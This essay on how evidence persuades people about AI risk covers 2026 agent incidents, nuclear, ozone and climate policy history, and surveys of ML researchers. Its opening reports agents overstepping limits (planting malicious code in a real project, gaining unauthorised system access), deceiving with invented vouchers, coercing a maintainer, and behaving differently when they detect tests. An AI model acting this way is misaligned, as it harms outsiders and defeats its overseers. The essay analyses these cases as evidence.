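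Much of the charge of contrivance does not apply to the July incident, because nobody wrote a story in which deceiving a maintainer was the obvious move, and the maintainer was real. There has also been a case of coercion outside any test. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a human maintainer of a popular programming library to make him reverse his rejection of its proposed change. Before using such a case, an advocate should check whether the agent's owner had encouraged the behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects such reports from public posts, normally gives no score to behaviour that a user engineered.

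Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July are weaker answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the models had wrongly been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A skeptic can reasonably blame whoever set up the test. But Anthropic later found that Mythos 5's reasoning in one incident was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, so the setup may not be the whole explanation.

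The October replays largely answer the complaint about missing comparisons, because the researchers changed what the agent knew and counted how often it attacked. The replays don't settle the argument about intent. The term "motivated reasoning" comes from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues rely heavily on what models write while working and on their answers to questions, though they admit that it is unclear how to verify either.

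An advocate can leave intent out of some arguments. The maintainer had to deal with malicious code whatever the model intended, and a rule that keeps agents away from strangers' software doesn't depend on what the agents want. But intent matters when the argument is about catastrophe. An agent that overreaches to finish an assigned task might stop when the task ends or when developers change its training, while an agent with a lasting goal of its own would have reason to resist both. AISI's and OpenAI's explanations, that the agents were persisting at a task, point towards the first kind.

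### From an incident to a catastrophe

So an advocate who starts from the July incident still has to argue that later agents will succeed where this one failed, that developers won't reliably correct the behaviour, and that people won't be able to contain the damage. Skeptics can cite the same incident, because a human reviewer stopped the code, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to cope. UK AISI agrees that ordinary good practice limited the damage, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

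With the conditions and the missing steps included, the case might sound like this:

> In July 2026 a government institute gave an AI agent a hacking exercise. The agent tried to plant malicious code in a real project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer stopped it. The testers had switched off its safety filters and left it online. In later simulations, it carried on even when its notes said the target was a real person. Newer models from the company that made the agent do this far less, but they are also better at noticing tests. Until the company can tell whether it has fixed the problem, it shouldn't give more capable agents more freedom.

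This version is less frightening than the headline one, and it doesn't establish that AI could cause extinction. But it mentions that the filters were switched off, so a skeptic who looks up the incident won't find that the advocate left that out.

### Whether the evidence changed minds

Several people changed their minds about AI in the months after these incidents, and one of them explained why in detail. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that he now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He attributes the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. His first piece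 of evidence is METR's report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

Patel had been skeptical on a particular point, arguing for a year and a half that models were less useful at work because they lacked basic learning abilities. He still makes that argument, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work. He was replying to a reader called Jim, who used AI at work every day and wrote that this was "not what I am seeing at all". Jim had observed evidence too, and an advocate may find it hard to outweigh someone's daily experience at work with a chart of benchmark scores.

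The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

Both updates concern how soon AI will be capable of certain things, and someone can accept an earlier date without thinking that AI is any more likely to turn on people. The skeptics in the 2023 study, for instance, expected very capable AI but little danger. An earlier date should worry a person more if they think safety work needs time, but the advocate may have to argue for that premise separately.

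Erdil had seen the same year of progress when he debated Kokotajlo in late November, but his median date for full automation was 2040. He took AI's abilities seriously, and expected that by the next year it would beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel, who hosted the debate, noted that the two men also disagreed about how well very powerful AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Proofs in mathematics can't settle those questions. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to them, though a skeptic can point to a great many uneventful conversations as counterevidence.

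The clearest recorded change of mind about danger was AISI's own. With earlier models, it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not thought it clearly necessary to tell agents not to manipulate outsiders. After July it required testers to justify internet access each time, began building monitoring that can block an agent as it acts, and advised other evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour so severe. But the change concerned accidents in testing, which it is AISI's job to look for, and AISI gave no probability of catastrophe.

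Evidence about politicians is thinner. The Record reported that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. A politician can ask those questions without believing that AI could end the world.

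## Nuclear, ozone and climate warnings: what moved governments

The AI incidents of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know what laws will follow, but governments have had decades to respond to scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and climate change. If concrete evidence is what persuades governments, they should have acted soon after the evidence became concrete, and seldom before. The record partly supports that claim and partly contradicts it.

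### Bohr's meeting with Churchill

On 16 May 1944, 14 months before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went to see Winston Churchill about the bomb. Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to work out international control of the weapon before anyone used it, because he expected an arms race with the Soviet Union otherwise. Churchill kept interrupting to discuss other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. When Bohr asked whether he could send a letter, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to receive one, "but not about politics".

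Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, used British archives to show that senior officials had arranged the meeting, although it looks like a story about an unworldly scientist with an abstract argument. Sir John Anderson, who ran the British atomic project, had already put the case to Churchill twice that spring without success. His colleagues then coached Bohr. One of them, worried about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper", insisted on a short written summary, and Cherwell joined him at the meeting to show that Bohr was not speaking only for himself. The argument therefore had expert backing, a famous messenger and support from Churchill's own advisers.

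Churchill already believed such a weapon was possible. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, he alluded to atomic bombs in a popular article in 1927 and, eight weeks before two chemists in Berlin discovered fission, told four million newspaper readers that nuclear energy might soon be harnessed. Hymans thinks Churchill still only vaguely understood how much the bomb would change. He also badly wanted a lasting atomic partnership with the Americans, and Bohr's proposal meant bringing in the Russians.

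Anderson's group next helped Bohr reach President Roosevelt. Bohr left their August meeting thinking Roosevelt was sympathetic. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum that rejected international control and called for enquiries into whether Bohr was leaking information.

Churchill got concrete evidence in July 1945, when news of the first successful test reached him at the Potsdam Conference. It didn't bring him closer to Bohr's view that the bomb's power was a reason for control. He saw that power as a reason to keep the weapon, and the head of the British army recorded him exclaiming that the Allies could now threaten to "blot out Moscow" and other Soviet cities.

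### The Franck Report

A month before that test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a similar argument to the American government in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area, and said that using it on Japan without such a demonstration would make an arms race inevitable. But the officials they were writing for had largely made up their minds. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

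The scientists were in effect asking the government to persuade Japan with concrete evidence. Officials doubted this would work. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they feared that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the target area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The project's scientific panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender.

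The Interim Committee accepted the forecast but rejected the remedy because it cared more about ending the current war. It had already discussed the likelihood that another country, presumably Russia, would eventually build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, well within the ten years. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and his advisers found the report's recommendations unpersuasive.

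After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the danger of nuclear weapons was no longer theoretical. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control atomic energy. The plan failed. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. More evidence of what a bomb could do would not have resolved this, because neither government trusted the other to keep an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the failure for lessons about other powerful technologies and warn that this kind of cooperation may itself be risky.

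### Baby teeth and the test ban

The campaign against nuclear fallout had much more concrete evidence, and governments did act. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on pastures, passed into cows' milk, and ended up in children's bones and teeth. From December 1958, researchers and volunteers in St. Louis asked families to send in their children's baby teeth.

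The first results of the Baby Tooth Survey appeared in *Science* in November 1961, according to the survey's WordDisk entry. They showed that strontium-90 levels had almost tripled since nuclear testing began, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

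The baby-tooth studies probably did more to help President Kennedy win support for the test ban treaty than to make him want it. The page for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* study says that he cited the findings when he signed. But PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, an article friendly to the tooth researchers, says that he was already seeking a test ban. He had other reasons to want one, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. His speech about "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" came in July 1963, after the three governments had finished negotiating. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the tooth study enters politics when a physician, Eric Reiss, presents its results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

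The study is best known for finding that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born in 1950. This finding came too late to influence even the Senate vote, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their baby teeth until about 1969.

Even so, the case is fairly good evidence that concrete warnings persuade people. Parents could imagine the harm, scientists could measure it in their own children, and the remedy worked quickly. The average level of strontium-90 in baby teeth halved within about four years. But the treaty dealt only with the harm that had moved people. Governments could still test underground, where the fallout mostly stayed, and the United States and the Soviet Union did so for decades while their arsenals grew in the arms race Bohr had warned about.

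### *The Day After* and its viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow collapse that follows. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. Campaigners for a "freeze" on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and expected the film to bring them many new supporters. Conservatives feared that it would, and psychiatrists prepared for widespread distress.

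Everyone knew the date in advance, so researchers could measure the film's effect on viewers. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast that evening. The film did not transform people's views on defence, armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising change was that people rallied behind President Reagan, whom the film's supporters had hoped to pressure. Overpeck cites a university poll that found no change in support for a freeze. The crisis hotlines received few calls.

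Support for a freeze had little room to grow. By 1982, some polls already showed about eight in ten Americans in favour, although as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. The film showed that nuclear war would be horrible, which both sides already believed. They disagreed about whether more weapons made war more or less likely, and a film about the aftermath could not settle that. A television programme interviewed one family from each side. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought the film would slap complacent people in the face. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda to stop Americans from defending themselves.

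Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to do anything about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't seen the film, so the publicity probably caused some of them. The study had no comparison group that had escaped the controversy, and people who say they intend to campaign may not do so.

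### *The Day After* and Reagan

Many people believe the film mattered because of its effect on Reagan. *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War* (Craig, 2023) argues that the film and several alarming events in autumn 1983 helped turn him from confrontation to diplomacy. Reagan saw it at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*).

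People who quote that line often leave out Reagan's reaction, which comes next. He wrote that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On 18 November, he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" by saying it showed why they must keep doing what they were doing. Secretary of State George Shultz made roughly that argument on ABC straight after the broadcast.

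Reagan's tone towards Moscow did soften. On 16 January 1984 he gave a speech calling for dialogue and smaller arsenals. The Office of the Historian's *158. Editorial Note* records that officials had discussed the need for one on 19 November, the day before the broadcast. The idea for the speech therefore can't have come from the public's reaction, though it could have come from Reagan's private viewing in October.

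Reagan had begun to change before he saw the film, which is the harder problem for Craig's argument. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes him saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In early 1983, Shultz arranged for him to talk to the Soviet ambassador for two hours, his first meeting with a Soviet official as president. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* uses this to question the historian Beth Fischer's thesis that Reagan reversed course after October 1983. Fischer lists three causes: the film, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner, and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that many accounts say the Soviets nearly mistook for an attack.

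In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes that last story, arguing from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. But he allows that some people in the West may have sincerely believed that war had been close. If Reagan was one of them, a false belief helped to make him more careful.

The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* treats the film as one factor among many and calls it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War. That assessment seems about right. The film clearly upset Reagan, and it may have added weight to a military briefing on nuclear war that November, which he called "most sobering". But the United States still sent new missiles to Europe that month, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy.

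### Ozone: a treaty based on a forecast

The ozone layer is the best-known success of environmental diplomacy, and many people remember it as a case in which a hole appeared in the sky and governments acted. The order of events was different. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields people from that same light:

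Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The industry pointed out that the argument was a chain of inferences from laboratory chemistry about damage decades away.

| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
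| 1974 | Theory only | Began inquiries |
| 1976–78 | The US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory; nobody had measured a loss | The United States banned most CFC spray cans |
| 1979–84 | The Academy's forecast of eventual loss fell from 16.5% to 2–4% | Did little more |
| March 1985 | Still no measured loss | Signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists reported the Antarctic hole, cause unknown | Continued talks |
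| September 1987 | Scientists still disputed the cause of the hole | Signed the Montreal Protocol, to halve CFC use by 1998 |
| Late 1987 to March 1988 | Aircraft measurements tied the hole to chlorine; a review found losses over the northern hemisphere | Prepared tighter limits |
| June 1990 | Strong evidence of cause and damage | Agreed to end CFC use by 2000 |

The American ban on CFC spray cans is the clearest case of a government acting before it had concrete evidence. It came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But the ban was easy to adopt, because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants could do the same job, and many consumers had already stopped buying the cans. When regulators turned to refrigeration and foam, where substitutes were worse, progress stalled.

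Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in May 1985 that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors. No model had predicted the loss, so it was not obviously evidence for the theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone, and some scientists thought that winds or the solar cycle might be responsible.

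Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, insisted in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic ozone hole was not part of the case for the Montreal Protocol. By his account, delegates worked from global models and set the Antarctic aside until someone could explain it. The research flights from southern Chile that tied the hole to CFCs were still under way when 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and their first results came out two weeks later. Benedick had reason to present diplomats as far-sighted, and delegates who had seen the satellite pictures of the hole probably had them in mind during the talks. The hole probably added urgency, but it couldn't have given delegates proof that CFCs were to blame, because nobody had that proof yet.

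### Why ozone was easier

Fear of skin cancer, a disease voters already knew about, also built support for limiting CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecast millions of additional American deaths over the following century if CFC use kept growing. The forecast didn't identify individual victims, but people only had to accept the familiar idea that more ultraviolet light causes more cancer. Reagan had recently had skin cancers removed. When his Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, newspapers ridiculed the idea.

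The second was money. In 1987 the President's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that controls were worth far more than they cost, which helped to win over an administration that disliked regulation. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites EPA estimates from the year after the signing that put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so the United States had reason to act without trusting others to keep their promises. The sums depend on assumptions about deaths a century away, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 to reverse that conclusion.

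American industry also changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and then largely stopped, because they cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them without a rule. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. A worldwide rule would hold its European competitors to the same terms and create a market for new chemicals. Britain and France, which also had large producers, still resisted deep cuts. The 50% reduction was a compromise between their position and an American proposal to eliminate nearly all CFCs.

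What happened next is much better evidence that concreteness persuades. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Profits from substitutes surely made this easier, but the company's interests had not changed in those three weeks, while the evidence had. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992. So theory and cheap remedies were enough to get a treaty, and governments replaced its partial limit with a ban after scientists had measured the damage.

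### Climate: strong evidence and slow action

On the evidence alone, governments should have moved at least as fast on climate change. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and later research has narrowed that range without moving it far. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate he was 99% confident that the warming was not natural variation. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

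The cost of the remedy explains much of this. A few dozen companies made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, for a limited number of uses. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in 1990 nothing could replace them at a similar price. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Later research suggests much larger damages from warming, so the benefit estimate is probably far too low. But to politicians at the time, the treaty looked like a bad bargain for their own country, and much of the benefit would go to foreigners and people not yet born.

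In July 1997, the American Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Many of those senators accepted the science but, like Churchill and the Interim Committee, rejected the terms.

Opponents also attacked the evidence. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in *Science* in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had been forecasting warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed doubt. The evidence was easier to attack because carbon dioxide accumulates over generations and any single flood or heatwave could have happened without the buildup, so for years there was no equivalent of the satellite images of the ozone hole.

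Governments did act on climate change, but slowly. Britain set a legally binding emissions target in 2008 after a campaign that AI advocates now use as a benchmark for recruiting politicians. The price of electricity from new solar plants fell by roughly 90% in the ten years from 2009, and many countries then built them quickly, including some whose voters care little about the climate. Scientists also became more certain in those years, but they had already been very confident, so this change was smaller than the fall in price.

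### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate campaigners have tried to overcome doubt by telling people how many scientists agree. They reason that people underestimate the agreement, and will worry more and support action once they learn its extent. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this and also that 88% agree it is a crisis, while a control group read neither.

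The 97% message raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), enough to put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. Beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which puts the average reader above 52–54% of the control group. Worry rose by 0.05, too little to distinguish from zero with confidence, and support for public action did not directly increase. The crisis message did no better than the simpler one. People on the right and those who distrusted climate scientists were among those who moved most, so the message didn't backfire with skeptics.

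People can evidently learn what experts think without changing their own view much. The participants were online volunteers who each read one short message, so a long campaign might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the effect of a single message fades.

An even larger study, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), compared 11 ways of influencing people's climate beliefs and actions, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The method that strengthened belief most used a more direct kind of concreteness. It made climate change feel closer by having people think about its effects on their own lives and region, and it raised belief by 2.3%. All 11 methods had small effects, mostly on people who weren't already skeptics, and none made people do more of a tedious task that led to real trees being planted.

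AI advocates who borrow the consensus message face another difficulty, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus. In the 2024 survey, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of extinction or a similar loss at 10% or higher, depending on the wording of the question. They were also making forecasts, whereas climate scientists were reporting something they had measured.

### Solution aversion

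Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay argued in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that people also sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. In one experiment, American participants read the same scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise this century. Some also read about a remedy based on government regulation, while others read about a free-market remedy in which American companies would profit from green technology.

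Given the same climate science, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said when the proposed remedy was regulation, and 55% agreed when it was the free market. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two versions. In a separate experiment on violent burglaries, people who favoured gun control showed a similar pattern, judging such burglaries less common when the text proposed looser gun laws as the answer.

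These experiments were small, used a single text on each topic, and measured what people said immediately afterwards. Some of the difference may also come from distrust of the source rather than dislike of the remedy. A Republican who reads about warming in a text that promotes regulation may reasonably suspect that the writer is exaggerating to support a policy. Either way, an advocate who presents the danger and a drastic remedy together may make the danger harder to believe.

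Many proposed remedies for AI risk are drastic. A free-market skeptic who first hears about the risk from someone demanding a global ban may be reacting to the ban. The advocate can test this by asking whether the risk would seem more plausible if the remedy were private insurance, liability in court, or a contract for companies that make secure computer chips. If the skeptic's estimate of the risk changes with the remedy, the disagreement is partly about policy. Otherwise, changing the proposal won't help, and the advocate should return to the evidence. Similarly, an advocate who already wants to break up large technology companies may accept a weak argument that AI is dangerous.

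It would be dishonest to offer a mild remedy to win agreement and demand a drastic one later. An advocate who thinks only a ban would work can still discuss the danger separately from the remedy, but has to give that view if the listener asks what should be done.

### The cases side by side

The table separates fallout from the arms race, because governments treated them so differently.

| Case | Evidence | Visible victims | Cost of action | Main opponents | Outcome |
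|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms race, 1944–46 | Forecast, then two destroyed cities | None, then well over 100,000 dead | Giving up a military advantage | Churchill, American officials, then Soviet distrust | No control |
| Fallout, 1958–63 | Radioactive material in teeth and milk | Children at risk | Low, since tests could move underground | Weapons laboratories, some generals | Ban on atmospheric tests |
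| Ozone, 1974–90 | Theory, then measured loss | Forecast cancer patients | Low for most uses | CFC producers, at first | Treaty, then phase-out |
| Climate, 1979 onwards | Theory and steadily better measurement | Many, but hard to attribute | High until recently | Fossil-fuel companies, exporters, many voters | Slow and partial action |

Cost is the column that best matches the outcomes. Governments acted where a remedy was cheap and let them keep most of what they wanted. Evidence is a weaker match, since the arms race continued after Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before there was proof that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer.

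But these three histories can't show how much concreteness matters by itself. An experiment would vary only the evidence, whereas in these cases other things varied too, including how hard it was to act. Fallout had the most personal evidence and also an easy remedy, so either could explain the 1963 treaty. The evidence also changed during each case, often because governments were already interested enough to fund research. DuPont's three weeks in 1988 come closest to a clean comparison, but they involve only one company.

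The choice of cases also introduces bias, because the scientists were broadly right in all three, which is why advocates remember them. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Many governments took such fears seriously, and some responded with coercive birth-control programmes. Judging how far to trust a new warning requires counting the failures too. A list of successes can't refute a skeptic who thinks AI risk is more like Ehrlich's famine than like ozone depletion.

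### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Ozone scientists had a single quantity to measure, so every country could agree on how much ozone there was over Antarctica and whether a treaty was working. No instrument measures how close AI is to escaping human control. Tests of misbehaviour produce different results depending on how researchers set them up, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas CFCs behaved the same whether or not anyone was measuring them.

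Substitutes are also harder to find for AI than they were for CFCs, which makes AI more like fossil fuels in 1990 in this respect. DuPont could sell a different gas that cooled a refrigerator almost as well, but the ability that would make an AI system dangerous may be the same one that makes it valuable. Narrower systems could replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting the shape of proteins, but a customer who wants an agent that can do any office job has no harmless equivalent to buy.

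Only a few governments owned nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone else had a use for them, whereas private companies build AI and more than a billion people use it. Governments can still regulate companies more easily than they can disarm each other. But a country that restrains its own AI companies gives up growth and perhaps military strength unless its rivals do the same, which is the problem that defeated Bohr and the Baruch Plan.

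Finally, the damage to the ozone layer was reversible. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's theory and the Montreal Protocol, and the damage done in that time is slowly healing. When proof arrived in 1988, there was still time to strengthen the protocol, which had been a half-measure. If AI took control away from people permanently, proof that came afterward would be too late to act on. Advocates use this difference to argue for acting on theory. Skeptics reply that the same argument would justify acting on any irreversible disaster someone can imagine. The history of ozone gives them some support, because the early steps governments took on theory alone cost little.

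## Persuading machine-learning researchers

A government considering rules for AI will consult machine-learning researchers, just as governments relied on chemists to judge whether the ozone theory was sound. Many of these researchers doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. They can check an advocate's technical claims, so an argument that impresses a general audience may only annoy them.

### Which introductions researchers liked

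In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study with randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the introductions roughly from best to worst on the three ratings combined.

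| Introduction | Author, with job in 2022 | Format |
|---|---|---|
| *More is Different for AI* | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning professor | Four blog posts |
| *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Vael Gates, who ran the pilot | 48 minutes of a talk |
| *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman, language-model researcher | Essay |
| *Frequent arguments about alignment* | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | Blog post |
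| *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell, AI professor | Short essay |
| *Current work in AI Alignment* | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Talk |
| *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at Open Philanthropy | Essay |
| *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Joseph Carlsmith, analyst at Open Philanthropy | 37 minutes of a talk |

Participants repeatedly asked for realism, empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They objected to philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates noted that effective altruists liked the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, which ranked in the bottom three. Advocates' favourites are evidently a poor guide to what this audience will like.

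It is harder to say why the researchers disliked them. One commenter pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith may have been the most direct about existential risk, so participants may have been reacting to the conclusion rather than the style. Another noted that Steinhardt hardly discusses AI risk until the last of the four posts, and that an article on a different subject could have won. Nobody asked participants before or after reading how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and someone can enjoy a text and agree with all of it without becoming less skeptical.

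Everyone also saw the introductions in the same order, so a later one may have ranked lower because participants were tired or had objected to an earlier one. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Gates's talk ranked second despite being longer than Carlsmith's. The pilot provides useful evidence about what puts researchers off, but almost none about what changes their minds.

### An hour of conversation

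Gates had earlier tried something closer to persuasion. Gates's *Interviews* describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two of the same conferences. Gates asked about two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

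The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that normal development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal. Some thought AI would never become so capable. Of the 30 people who at some point said that humanity would never build advanced AI, nine later estimated when it might.

Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is better evidence than the pilot because it concerns beliefs and was collected months later. But participants were judging their own change of mind, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry. The study also had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed.

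Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where committed skeptics barely changed their views in eight weeks. Most of Gates's participants had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and the interviewers had the impression that people who had not thought about advanced AI before were more likely to revise their forecasts. An hour-long interview may therefore sway people who have never considered the question far more than those who have.

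### Does unfamiliarity explain skepticism?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set out to measure how well AI experts know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that Field also belonged to.

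Many respondents didn't know basic AI-safety terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

Respondents' beliefs tended to form two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. But the clusters overlapped. Before the reading exercise, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such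 risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

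That claim is stronger than the data support. The strongest of these correlations was −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that AI could be switched off, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers (0.30² = 0.09). Familiarity had almost no relationship with whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried read about AI safety, and some work on it. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, since 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence".

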